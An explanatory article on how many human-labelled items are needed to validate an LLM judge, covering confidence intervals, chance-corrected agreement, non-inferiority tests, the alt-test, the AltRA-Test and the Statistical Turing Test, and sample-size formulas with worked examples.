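# How many human-annotated items are needed to validate an LLM judge

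## What it means to validate an LLM judge, and what makes a sample large enough

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that rates, labels or compares texts in place of a human annotator. Researchers use them to mark chatbot answers, pick the better of two summaries, or sort thousands of posts into categories, because models are faster and much cheaper than people. Validating a judge means comparing its labels with human labels on the same sample of items before relying on it. An item is whatever receives one label, such as an answer, a pair of answers or an image. Sample size matters because human labels are expensive, but Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, observes that validation studies do not typically justify their sample sizes.

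Suppose a company wants a judge to mark its chatbot's answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Three annotators, A, B and C, each label the same 100 answers, and the company merges their votes into one majority label per answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard practice. A label that researchers treat as correct is called a gold label. The judge matches the majority label on 74 of the 100 answers. Real validations often look like this. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) had three of its authors label 100 generated texts, and its judge reached 80.9% accuracy against the human labels.

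### Three uses for the same labels

The company may want to decide whether the judge can replace an annotator. Replacement tests designed for this decision include the alt-test, from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), and the AltRA-Test, from *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026).

The goal may instead be to estimate how often the judge and annotators agree, without setting a pass mark. The sample is then large enough if it keeps the margin of error acceptably small, such as plus or minus five percentage points.

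A third company might only want to know what share of its chatbot's answers is acceptable, and plan to run the judge on 50,000 of them. The judge's raw average will usually be wrong, and running it on more answers will not fix that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of the acceptable answers but also 30% of the unacceptable ones. If half of all answers are acceptable, that judge reports 60% (45% rightly accepted plus 15% wrongly). If 90% are acceptable, it reports 84%. If the two error rates are known, the company can correct the reported share by subtracting 0.30 and dividing by 0.60, which turns 0.60 back into 0.50 and 0.84 back into 0.90. It has to estimate those rates from human labels, and any error in the estimates carries over into the corrected average. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty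 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the number of human labels behind a correction, together with confidence intervals.

The number of human labels needed differs accordingly. In one of the cases that Lee and colleagues calculate, about 200 human labels make the uncertainty interval around the corrected average less than 0.1 wide. Kim treats human ratings as the main data and judge ratings as a supplement, and finds that 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 judge ratings can give an estimate as precise as 200 human ratings alone. This requires the judge's ratings to predict the human ratings well, with an R² of 0.70, meaning that they account for 70% of the variation in the human ratings.

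### How far a sample can stray

Another 100 answers from the same chatbot would have given a figure other than 74. The standard error measures how much the figure typically varies from sample to sample. For a proportion *p* observed on *n* items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 100), or about 0.044. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

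A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For the company's judge, it runs from 0.65 to 0.83. With 400 answers and the same match rate, it would run from 0.70 to 0.78. The standard error is largest when *p* is 0.5. *MAPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for AI agents, uses this worst case to calculate a margin of at most 2.2 percentage points for its manual check of 2,000 items. The same calculation for 100 items gives 9.8 points.

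The "95%" describes the method rather than any single interval. If all the assumptions behind the intervals held, including random sampling, 95% of the intervals from very many studies would contain the true value (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). The assumptions become less reliable with few items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) considers the usual bell-curve approximation acceptable above about 100 items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) is stricter and calls for a few hundred. In one of its simulations with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is small, but it means that small validations are a little less certain than they look. The formula also fails at the extremes, where a judge that matches 100 labels out of 100 gets an interval of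 zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. For small samples, the paper recommends other formulas, such as the Wilson interval.

Researchers often use the bootstrap for quantities whose standard error has no convenient formula. They treat the sample as a stand-in for the population and draw new samples from it, putting each item back after drawing it. *Robust statistical methods and the credibility movement of psychological science* gives the example of drawing 3, 4, 3, 4, 1 from the values 1, 4, 3, 1, 8. The company would draw 100 answers this way from its 100, some more than once and some not at all, recompute its result, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of those results forms a confidence interval. The bootstrap cannot make up for answers that the original sample missed.

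### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose the majority accepts 80 of the 100 answers. A judge that accepts everything, without reading a word, then matches 80 labels. Chance-corrected measures remove this kind of unearned credit. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, calculate kappa for two obstetricians who read 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 85% of them. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. If each had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of traces. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that accepts everything would score 0. Krippendorff's alpha, common in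 this field, also corrects for chance and can be used with several annotators and missing labels. Kappa is still imprecise when the sample is small. With only 20 traces, the 95% interval around 0.69 runs from 0.38 to 1.00.

### From an estimate to a verdict

Deciding whether a judge can replace human annotators requires a statistical test. A test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that the data may give grounds to reject. In the most familiar tests, the null hypothesis is that two things do not differ. That doesn't suit this decision, because a company may accept a judge that is slightly worse than a person but far cheaper. Medical researchers face the same problem with cheaper drugs and use a non-inferiority test, which Trebach, Graebner and Su (2025) explain for clinicians in *Evidence-Based Toxicology*. Its null hypothesis is that the new option is worse than the old one by more than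 a set margin. Rejecting it supports the claim that any loss stays within the margin.

Here is how that might go for the company, with B's labels as the yardstick and a margin of 10 percentage points. Annotator A matches B on 68 answers and the judge matches B on 66. On 17 answers only A matches B, on 15 only the judge does, and on the other 68 they tie. Scoring these as +1, −1 and 0 gives an average of 0.02 in A's favour. The t-test takes the distance between this average and the margin and divides it by the standard error of the average, which is 0.057:

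*t* = (0.02 − 0.10) / 0.057 ≈ −1.4

The p-value, calculated from *t*, is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the judge if the judge were exactly 10 points worse and every other assumption held. Here it is about 0.08. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis at 0.05 or below, so the judge fails. If the company labelled 200 answers and found exactly the same proportions, *t* would become −2.0, the p-value would drop to about 0.02, and the judge would pass without being any better. A margin of 20 points would also have let it pass easily with the original 100 answers. Trebach and colleagues therefore insist that investigators justify the margin, since a bad option can pass if the margin is too wide, and the sample needed becomes unrealistically large if it is too narrow.

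The test can wrongly pass a judge that is worse than the margin allows (a false positive) or wrongly fail one that is within the margin (a false negative). The 0.05 cut-off keeps the false positive rate to about 5% over many uses of the test. Adding items mainly increases the test's power, which is the probability that it passes a judge that is within the margin. If the company's judge really is 2 points behind A, the power is roughly 40% with 100 answers and a little over 60% with 200.

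So a failed test on a small sample is weak evidence against a judge. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value above 0.05 does not show that the null hypothesis is true, and that a p-value is not the probability that it is true. Both misreadings are common, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such errors even among people with advanced statistical training.

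Estimating an agreement rate and testing whether it exceeds a threshold also require different sample sizes, even when everything else is the same. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that three observers need 144 cases to estimate an agreement rate of about 80% to within five percentage points. The same observers need 191 cases to show with 80% power that agreement exceeds 80% when the true rate is 85%.

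### When the annotators disagree

It is tempting to read the judge's 74 matches as a school mark. But what would a person have scored?

Suppose each annotator picks the right label 80% of the time and errs independently of the others. Two annotators then agree on only 68% of answers, and a fourth, equally accurate person would match the majority vote of three annotators on about 74%. A judge that scores 74% has therefore done as well as a competent human. (Each of the three matches the majority on 84%, but only because their own vote counts towards it.) If the annotators were right 95% of the time, the fourth person would match the majority on 94%, and 74% would be a poor result. Omar and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy against a majority vote has a ceiling below 100%, that the ceiling depends on the task, and that you need to know it to tell whether a score is good.

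A judge can pass the alt-test on one dataset with lower accuracy than a judge that fails it on another. Calderon and colleagues found an example using models from 2024. On WAX, annotators choose among 16 types of relationship between two words, and pairs of annotators agree only 33% of the time. A judge passed there with an accuracy of 0.39. On MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations with chatbots, a judge with an accuracy of 0.68 failed. The datasets also differ in size and in the margin allowed, so human disagreement may not fully explain the different verdicts.

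It helps to compare the judge's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other, if both are measured the same way. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a benchmark in which nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28 between the judge and the median of the nine ratings, and 0.23 among the students themselves. That comparison favours the judge, because a median is a steadier target than any one student's ratings. When the paper scored each student against the median of the other eight, the human figure rose to 0.40. The humans' lead over the judge was not statistically significant, since 124 items can settle little when people disagree this much. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports a judge whose kappa with human labels was 0.405 to 0.469, which is low by most standards, but two humans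 reached only 0.395 on the same items. With only 30 items, the result shows only that the judge was in the same range as the humans.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that when criteria are ambiguous, or people disagree on principle, many items may have no gold label. A replacement test can still compare the judge with human annotators, but it doesn't make the annotators a better standard. Trebach and colleagues similarly warn that if a new drug is shown to be no worse than an ineffective one, doctors still don't have a drug that works well.

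### The figures in circulation

The sample sizes that researchers quote most often were meant for different purposes. Calderon and colleagues advise against using the t-test with fewer than 30 items because its bell-curve assumption may fail, but a valid test on 30 items can still have very little power. They recommend 50 to 100 items for passing the alt-test, and that figure depends on a generous margin. Omar and colleagues' figure of about 100 items is often enough for the AltRA-Test, which has a different margin. None of these figures was meant for measuring agreement to within a few points or for correcting a judge's average. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) gives practical advice to label 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure the judge is supposed to catch. Those examples are used to build the judge as well as check it. Husain and Shankar reserve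 40 to 45% of them, or between 40 and 90 items, for the final test.

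## Tests of whether a judge can replace a human annotator

The company's non-inferiority test compared the judge with annotator A, using B's labels as the reference. C's labels would have been an equally valid reference and might have changed the result. Calderon and colleagues designed the alt-test to remove that choice. Researchers compare the judge with each annotator in turn, using the remaining annotators' labels as the reference. In the AltRA-Test and the older Statistical Turing Test, researchers instead replace human labels with the judge's and check whether the whole panel still agrees about as well as before.

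### The alt-test, step by step

The alt-test needs a random sample of items and, preferably, at least three annotators, because with only two there is no consensus to compare anyone with.

1. Leave out one annotator, say A.
2. On each item, score how well the judge's label agrees with the labels of the remaining annotators. Score A's label in the same way.
3. Give the judge a 1 if its score is at least as high as A's, and a 0 otherwise. Give A a 1 or a 0 by the same rule. In a tie, both get a 1.
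4. Subtract the judge's number from A's. The result is +1 if A did better, −1 if the judge did better and 0 if they tied. Average this over all the items.
5. Run a one-sided t-test of whether the average difference is below the tolerance margin ε. If it is significantly below, the judge wins against A.
6. Do the same for every other annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The share of annotators against whom the judge wins is the winning rate, ω. The judge passes if ω is 0.5 or more.

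The t-test in step 5 works like the company's earlier one, with ε as the margin.

The agreement score in step 2 depends on the type of label. For categories, it is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label (accuracy). For numerical ratings, it is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical distance from the other ratings, with a minus sign so that higher scores are better. Suppose the remaining annotators rate a summary 3 and 4, A rates it 2 and the judge rates it 4. The judge's RMSE is √((1² + 0²)/2), or 0.71, and A's is √((1² + 2²)/2), or 1.58, so the judge does better on this item.

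*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses a simpler score than RMSE, the distance from the average of the other two annotators' ratings. Both scores give the same wins and ties, because the squared RMSE equals the squared distance from that average plus the variance of the other two ratings, and that variance is the same for the judge and the person.

For free text, researchers need a measure of similarity between two passages, and their choice of measure can change whether a judge passes. Calderon and colleagues compared descriptions of tangram pictures using several embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Gemini-1.5-Flash passed with one embedding model, winning against 66% of the annotators, and failed with another, winning against 32%.

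### One answer, then a hundred

Take a single chatbot answer. A and B call it acceptable, C calls it unacceptable, and the judge calls it acceptable.

When A is left out, the remaining labels are B's "acceptable" and C's "unacceptable". The judge and A each match one of them, so they tie. Leaving out B gives the same result. When C is left out, the remaining labels are both "acceptable". The judge matches both and C matches neither, so the judge does better than C.

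If the judge had sided with C, it would have tied with all three people. With A left out, the judge would match C and A would match B, one match each. With C left out, neither the judge nor C would match anyone. With three annotators and two possible labels, the judge does worse than a person only when A, B and C all agree and it contradicts them, and then it does worse than all three. It can do better than a person only when that person disagrees with the other two.

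Suppose the company's three annotators agree on 52 of the 100 answers, and each is the lone dissenter on another 16. The judge matches the majority on 74 answers, as before. It contradicts 12 of the unanimous verdicts, and it sides with the majority against annotator A on 11 answers, against B on 12 and against C on 11.

| Annotator left out | Judge better | Person better | Tie | Average difference | p-value at ε = 0.1 | p-value at ε = 0.15 |
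|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 12 | 77 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 76 | 0.00 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| C | 11 | 12 | 77 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.002 |

At ε = 0.1, all three p-values are below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the judge still fails because of the correction in step 6.

Each additional test is another chance of a false win. The tests also depend on each other, since every annotator helps to form the yardstick for the others. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th of them with

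(*i* / *m*) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*)

where *m* is the number of annotators. For three annotators, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The procedure finds the largest *i* whose p-value is within its threshold and counts that test and all those before it as wins. At ε = 0.1, the company's sorted p-values are 0.022, 0.032 and 0.032. None is within its threshold, so ω is 0. At ε = 0.15 all three are, and ω is 1. The same 100 answers take the judge from no wins to a clean sweep.

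With three annotators, ω can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the judge needs at least two wins to pass. That requires p-values well below 0.05: either the two smallest are at most 0.018, or all three are at most 0.027. The correction becomes stricter if the company wants to use the judge in several domains, because Calderon and colleagues recommend applying it to all the comparisons together. Five domains with three annotators each give 15 p-values, and the judge wins all 15 comparisons only if every p-value is at most 0.015.

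### Winning rate and advantage probability

ω is a count of significant results, so it depends on the margin and the number of items as well as on the judge. It also ignores the size of each win. Calderon and colleagues therefore define a second measure for comparing judges, the average advantage probability, ρ. For each annotator, take the share of items on which the judge agreed with the remaining annotators at least as well as that person did. ρ is the average of these shares. It involves no margin and no significance test.

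For the company's judge, the share is 88 out of 100 against each annotator (11 + 77 for A, 12 + 76 for B, 11 + 77 for C), so ρ is 0.88. Most of that comes from ties. A judge that tossed a coin would contradict about 26 of the 52 unanimous verdicts and still have a ρ of about 0.74. A better comparison is the same figure for the annotators, which is how often each of them did at least as well as the judge. Here it averages 0.89, so the judge and the annotators are about level.

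*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) had three annotators label 50 items for each of two tasks, and set ε = 0.15. On the first task, the judge's ρ was 0.89 and the humans' figure was 0.81, yet the judge won against only two of the three annotators. On the second, the figures were almost equal (0.897 and 0.885) and the judge won against all three. One annotator may have done much better than the others on the first task, which an average would not show.

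Comparing a model with the human average can also overstate how well it does against individual people. Calderon and colleagues give the example of an exam on which a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60, but it beats only one of the three people.

ω is useless in some studies because each annotator rates too few items. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators each rated only 10 pairs of texts. A t-test on 10 items has so little power that a low ω would reveal almost nothing about the judge, so the paper relies on ρ instead. ρ is a reasonable way to describe the judge, but it has no passing threshold, so it can't be used to decide whether the judge can replace an annotator.

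Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority label has a ρ of 1, the highest possible score. When the test leaves out a person who disagrees with the majority, that person's label loses a supporter and the majority label loses none. For numerical ratings scored by RMSE, a judge that always gives the average rating gets the perfect score. The alt-test therefore rewards a judge for matching the group's shared view, whether or not that view is correct.

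Ties cause trouble when one label dominates. In one part of SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, 89% of the majority ratings for consistency were a 5. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge giving every summary a 5 would pass. To prevent this, they weight each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is, so that each label counts equally overall. The weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 89 of 100 items have one label and 11 have the other, the weights are 1.12 and 9.09, and the effective sample size is about 39.

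### How wide the margin should be

Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are trusted experts, 0.15 when they are skilled (undergraduates or trained workers, for example) and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They accept a larger loss of quality when replacing experts mainly because it saves more money and time. Replacing a dermatologist, for example, saves far more than replacing an untrained worker on a simple task. Experts also tend to agree with each other more, which makes them a more reliable standard for comparison.

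The values of ε come partly from experience. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, almost every model passed on almost every dataset with ε above 0.3, and almost none passed with ε below 0.05. The team accepts any value that a researcher can justify.

An ε of 0.2 is more generous than it may look. Per 100 items, the judge may do worse than a person on up to 20 more items than it does better on. If the experts never disagree, the judge can never do better than any of them, so the average difference is its error rate, and a judge that mislabels 15 of every 100 items is within the margin. Calderon and colleagues say researchers should also consider the consequences of mistakes. This often favors a smaller ε than their rule of thumb gives, because people tend to hire experts for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

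The rule can also be read in more than one way. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), three graduate students checked whether a model's answers to 120 questions matched the correct ones. The paper uses 0.1 because the task takes little expertise, and its judge passed with an ω of 0.67. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* also used graduate students as annotators, but it uses 0.15 because they were skilled. Both readings follow the recommendation, but the company's judge would pass with one value and fail with the other.

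### The problem of weak annotators

Someone could game the alt-test by choosing bad annotators, an objection Calderon and colleagues raise themselves. This works in the example with three annotators because careless annotators agree unanimously less often, which leaves the judge fewer items on which to lose, and one disagrees with the other two more often, which gives the judge more chances to win.

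The extreme case is three annotators who label by tossing a coin. They agree unanimously on a quarter of the items, and each of them is the lone dissenter on another quarter. A judge that also tosses a coin contradicts half of the unanimous labels and disagrees with each lone dissenter half the time, so the average difference is zero. With 100 items and an ε of 0.2, *t* is about −4 and the judge passes easily, even though none of the labels depend on what the items contain.

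Calderon and colleagues reply that researchers should always report how well the annotators agree with each other and, if agreement is low, use a smaller ε, at most 0.1, and label more items. They also defend the result in principle. They argue that the test is for choosing between the judge and another person of the same kind as the annotators, so if those people are unreliable, a judge that does no worse is a fair substitute.

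That defence is sound, but of the three remedies, only reporting human agreement would alert a reader that the labels are worthless. With 200 items, the coin-tossing judge would usually pass at a margin of 0.1 as well, and more items make it easier for this judge to pass at any margin above zero, because it is as good as the annotators. A smaller ε does help against a judge that is somewhat worse than weak annotators, and labelling more items restores the power lost by shrinking the margin.

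A judge can fail the test even when the annotators are poor. Their disagreement makes the differences between judge and person more variable, so on a small sample the test may have too little power to pass a judge of similar quality.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant for a company that has one expert whose labels it trusts and can't hire more. Researchers compare the judge with several non-experts to see who matches the expert's labels better. The choice of non-experts can be abused in the same way, and Calderon and colleagues admit the procedure can't fully prevent this.

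### The AltRA-Test

The alt-test requires each annotator to have labelled enough items for a t-test, which rules out many datasets. Only nine of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used met the test's requirements. In Measuring-Hate-Speech, 7,912 annotators each labelled about six of the relevant items, and seven of the other datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the alt-test, designed the AltRA-Test for datasets like these.

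The AltRA-Test is a bootstrap. It goes like this.

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the items.
2. For each drawn item, pick *k* of its human labels at random. The usual *k* is three. Together these labels form the all-human panel.
3. Make a copy of the panel and, on every item, replace one randomly chosen label with the judge's. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both panels. Subtract the all-human alpha from the mixed one to get the gap, and add the margin.
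5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 several hundred times and sort the results. The judge passes if the 5% quantile, the value that only 5% of the results fall below, is above zero.

Omar and colleagues used 300 repetitions on real data, so about 285 of the results have to be above zero. The judge passes if replacing one human label per item almost never lowers the panel's agreement by more than the margin. Like the alt-test, this is a non-inferiority test, so it does not penalize a judge for raising agreement.

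None of these steps uses the annotators' identities. Krippendorff's alpha depends only on which labels each item received, so the same three people can label every item, or three new people can label each one. The only requirement is at least *k* human labels per item. As a workaround for the alt-test, Calderon and colleagues suggested joining people who labelled separate batches into artificial "combined annotators", but they warn that this may add variance and make the judge fail.

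### A margin that depends on the task

The alt-test's margin depends on who the annotators are. Omar and colleagues tie theirs to how much the annotators disagree:

margin = *c* × (1 − *R*)

Here *R* is the alpha of the all-human panel and *c* is 0.1 by default. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 − *R* is that ratio. With *c* at 0.1, the judge may increase the ratio by at most a tenth. If the all-human panel has an alpha of 0.90, the mixed panel's alpha may drop to 0.89, and if the all-human panel has an alpha of only 0.40, the mixed panel's may drop to 0.34. Omar and colleagues chose 0.1 from simulations in which they knew the correct labels.

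For panels larger than three, the margin is multiplied by 3/*k*, where *k* is the panel size. One label out of ten affects a panel's agreement less than one out of three, so without this adjustment a bad judge could go undetected in a large panel.

The company can run this test on its 100 answers too. If half of all the labels, from people and judge alike, are "acceptable", alpha is 0.362 for the three annotators and averages 0.353 when the judge replaces one of them. The margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.362), or 0.064, so the gap (−0.009) plus the margin is 0.055, which is above zero. But the result varies between bootstrap samples, with a standard error of nearly 0.07, and the judge fails because the 5% quantile is about −0.06.

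So this judge passes the alt-test with the margin for skilled annotators, fails it with the margin for crowd workers, and fails the AltRA-Test at the default setting. Its loss is well within the margin in all three cases, but with 100 answers, only the margin for skilled annotators leaves enough room for the uncertainty.

Omar and colleagues prove that, as the number of items grows, the chance of passing a judge whose loss is at or beyond the margin is at most 5%. The test may be slightly too strict in large samples because drawing a fresh panel for every item adds variation. The proof doesn't establish how many items are enough.

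A margin that grows with disagreement is widest when people barely agree, so even a judge that labels at random can pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. This is stricter than the alt-test's advice to report agreement, and it would rule out the coin-tossing annotators, whose alpha is about zero.

Pooling all the annotators can also hide a judge's disagreement with a smaller group, because the judge only has to fit the pool as a whole to pass. Researchers who know which group each label came from can run the test separately for each group. On DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with the pooled labels but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups.

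Omar and colleagues use the mixed panel's average alpha to compare judges with each other, just as the alt-test uses ρ.

### The Statistical Turing Test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of comparing panels in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* and named their procedure after the Turing test. They replace one annotator at a time with the judge, on every item that the annotator labelled, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the original group and for each altered one. They repeat this over several hundred bootstrap samples, then use two one-sided t-tests to check whether the average alpha with the judge is neither too far below the human average nor too far above it.

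Their margin is the difference between the first group's alpha and that of a second group of people who label the same items, multiplied by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. This is attractive because it ties the margin to variation that people already show among themselves. But if the two groups have nearly equal alphas, the margin is close to zero and hardly any judge can pass.

In their experiments, GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings and failed on judging the truth of political statements. On the political statements, alpha was 0.098 for the human annotators and 0.100 when the judge replaced one of them. The difference was only 0.002, but the margin was very uncertain, at 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030. Each group for this task had 43 annotators, so replacing one could not change alpha much. Even random labels lowered it only to 0.090.

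He and colleagues ask for at least 80 items, but this minimum may be too low. It comes from a formula for the number of items needed to estimate alpha, which includes the square of a value *z*. They set *z* to 0.95. In such formulas, *z* is normally the bell-curve cut-off for a confidence level, which for 95% is 1.645 (one-sided) or 1.96 (two-sided). Those values would raise the minimum to about 240 or 340 items.

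Another problem with the t-tests is that they treat each bootstrap sample as a separate observation, so a researcher can lower the p-value by drawing more bootstrap samples without labelling more items. He and colleagues saw p-values fall on the film ratings as they added bootstrap samples, and took this as a sign of stability. The AltRA-Test avoids this problem because more repetitions only make the estimate of the 5% quantile more precise.

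Unlike the other two tests, the Statistical Turing Test is an equivalence test. A judge passes only if its result is within a set margin of the human result, whether above or below. Suppose people reach an alpha of 0.60 and the margin is 0.05. A judge that raises the panel's agreement to 0.68 because it makes fewer careless mistakes than the person it replaced fails, as does one that lowers it to 0.52.

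Omar and colleagues found a real case of this on DICES-350. Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model, failed the Statistical Turing Test with a p-value of 0.08. When they kept only the half of the test that checks for a loss of agreement, the model passed with a p-value below 0.01.

A company that wants reliable labels at a lower price has little reason to reject a judge for being too consistent. A researcher may have good reason to do so when studying how people differ, such as in what they find offensive, because a judge that smooths out those differences would spoil the data. Omar and colleagues offer a two-sided version of the AltRA-Test for that purpose, but it requires its own value of *c* and considerably more items.

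## What statistical theory says about the number of items

On the same 100 answers, the company's judge won no comparisons at ε = 0.1 and all three at ε = 0.15. A standard sample-size formula explains the difference, and researchers can use it before they pay for any labels. Calderon and colleagues recommend choosing the number of items by simulation and give no formula for the alt-test, so the sample sizes below come from the standard formula.

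### The formula for one comparison

When the judge is compared with a single annotator, either one can do better on an item, or they can tie. The judge's true advantage, *a*, is the share of items on which the judge does better minus the share on which the annotator does better, over all the items the company might ever label. If the judge does better on 25% and the annotator on 11%, *a* is 0.14. The judge should win the comparison whenever *a* is above −ε.

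Each item adds +1, −1 or 0 to the average difference. The square of that score is 1 on an untied item and 0 on a tie, so the average square is simply the share of untied items. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

σ² = share of untied items − *a*²

*Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression for a medical problem with the same structure. In the trial behind the paper, each stroke patient has one ward round by video and one in person on the same day. Each round is right or wrong, and many patients are "ties".

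The standard error of the average is σ/√*n*. To win at the one-sided 5% level, the judge's observed advantage has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above −ε. To clear that bar in 80% of samples, its true advantage has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher. The distance from −ε to *a*, which is ε + *a*, must therefore equal 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ (*z* for the significance level + *z* for power)² × σ² / (ε + *a*)²

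With these two values of *z*, the first factor is about 6.18.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the formula in this way for comparing two language models on the same questions. Miller's version is two-sided, so 1.96 replaces 1.645, and it has no margin, so the smallest difference worth detecting replaces ε + *a*. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked the formula on real leaderboard results. For three pairs of models whose scores differed by 6 to 10 percentage points, Kotawala calculated the sample size for 80% power, drew 1,000 samples of that size and ran the test on each. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

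### The margin and the judge's advantage

The table gives the number of items needed for 80% power against one annotator if 36% of items are untied. The numbers are not corrected for multiple tests.

| Judge's true advantage (*a*) | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 99 | 222 | 885 |
| 0 | 56 | 99 | 223 |
| 0.05 | 36 | 56 | 99 |
| 0.10 | 25 | 35 | 55 |
| 0.14 | 19 | 26 | 37 |

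If the judge and the annotator are equally good, halving ε from 0.2 to 0.1 quadruples the number of items needed, from 56 to 223. Planners of medical non-inferiority trials also usually assume equal quality, according to *Superiority and non-inferiority*. But *Through the looking glass*, a guide to such trials, points out that the required sample is considerably smaller if the new treatment is actually a little better. Likewise, in the table, a judge that is 5 points better than the annotator needs fewer than half as many items at ε = 0.1 as one that is equally good.

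An advantage also makes the number of items less sensitive to the margin. Lowering ε from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the number of items by ((0.2 + *a*)/(0.1 + *a*))², whatever the share of ties. This factor is 4 when *a* is 0 and falls to 2 when *a* is about 0.14, where the formula gives 19 items for ε = 0.2 and 37 for ε = 0.1. This would explain a result that Calderon and colleagues got when they ran the alt-test on bootstrap samples of different sizes from real datasets. Lowering ε from 0.2 to 0.1 typically doubled the number of items needed to pass, rather than quadrupling it. They used the best judge on each dataset, so an advantage over many of the annotators is plausible. Passing took more than 19 and 37 items, as expected, because the full test includes a correction for several comparisons and some datasets have fewer ties.

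A judge that is slightly worse than the annotators can need many items even when it is well within the margin. With a margin of 0.1, a judge at *a* = −0.05 needs 885 items. The number grows without limit as *a* approaches −ε. At *a* = −ε, the judge wins 5% of the time however many items the company labels, and below −ε, labeling more items makes a win less likely. With ε = 0.2, a judge 25 points behind the annotators would win about 1% of the time with 50 items and 0.2% of the time with 200.

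A test can fail because it has too little power or because the judge's loss exceeds the margin. The company can fix only the first problem by labelling more answers. A confidence interval for *a* helps to tell the two apart. If the whole interval lies below −ε, further labelling is a waste of money.

### Ties reduce the number of items

The number of items is almost proportional to the share that are untied. These figures assume *a* = 0.

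| Share of items untied | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 36 | 143 |
| 36% | 56 | 223 |
| 50% | 78 | 310 |
| 100% | 155 | 619 |

The company's judge is in the first row. With two labels and three annotators, most comparisons end in a tie. Fine-grained ratings produce fewer ties, because two people's ratings are rarely equally far from the average of the others' ratings. Free text is scored with a decimal measure of similarity, so there may be hardly any ties. A judge that performs as well as the annotators then needs nearly three times as many items as in the 36% example.

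A high share of ties is not always a good sign, because items also tie when nearly all of them deserve the same label. If the company uses Calderon and colleagues' weighting for unbalanced labels, *n* in the formula has to be the effective sample size. In the earlier example, 100 items gave an effective sample size of 39, so reaching 56 would take about 143 items.

### What the correction for several tests costs

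Under the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, a judge compared with three annotators usually passes by getting two p-values of at most 0.018. This stricter threshold raises *z* from 1.645 to 2.093 and the first factor in the formula from 6.18 to 8.61, which increases the number of items needed by 39%. The table is again for 36% untied items and a judge that performs as well as the annotator.

| p-value needed | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 |
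|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no correction) | 56 | 223 |
| 0.027 (if all three reach it) | 69 | 276 |
| 0.018 (if two reach it) | 78 | 310 |
| 0.009 (if only one does) | 93 | 370 |

The last row is only for comparison, because one win isn't enough to pass.

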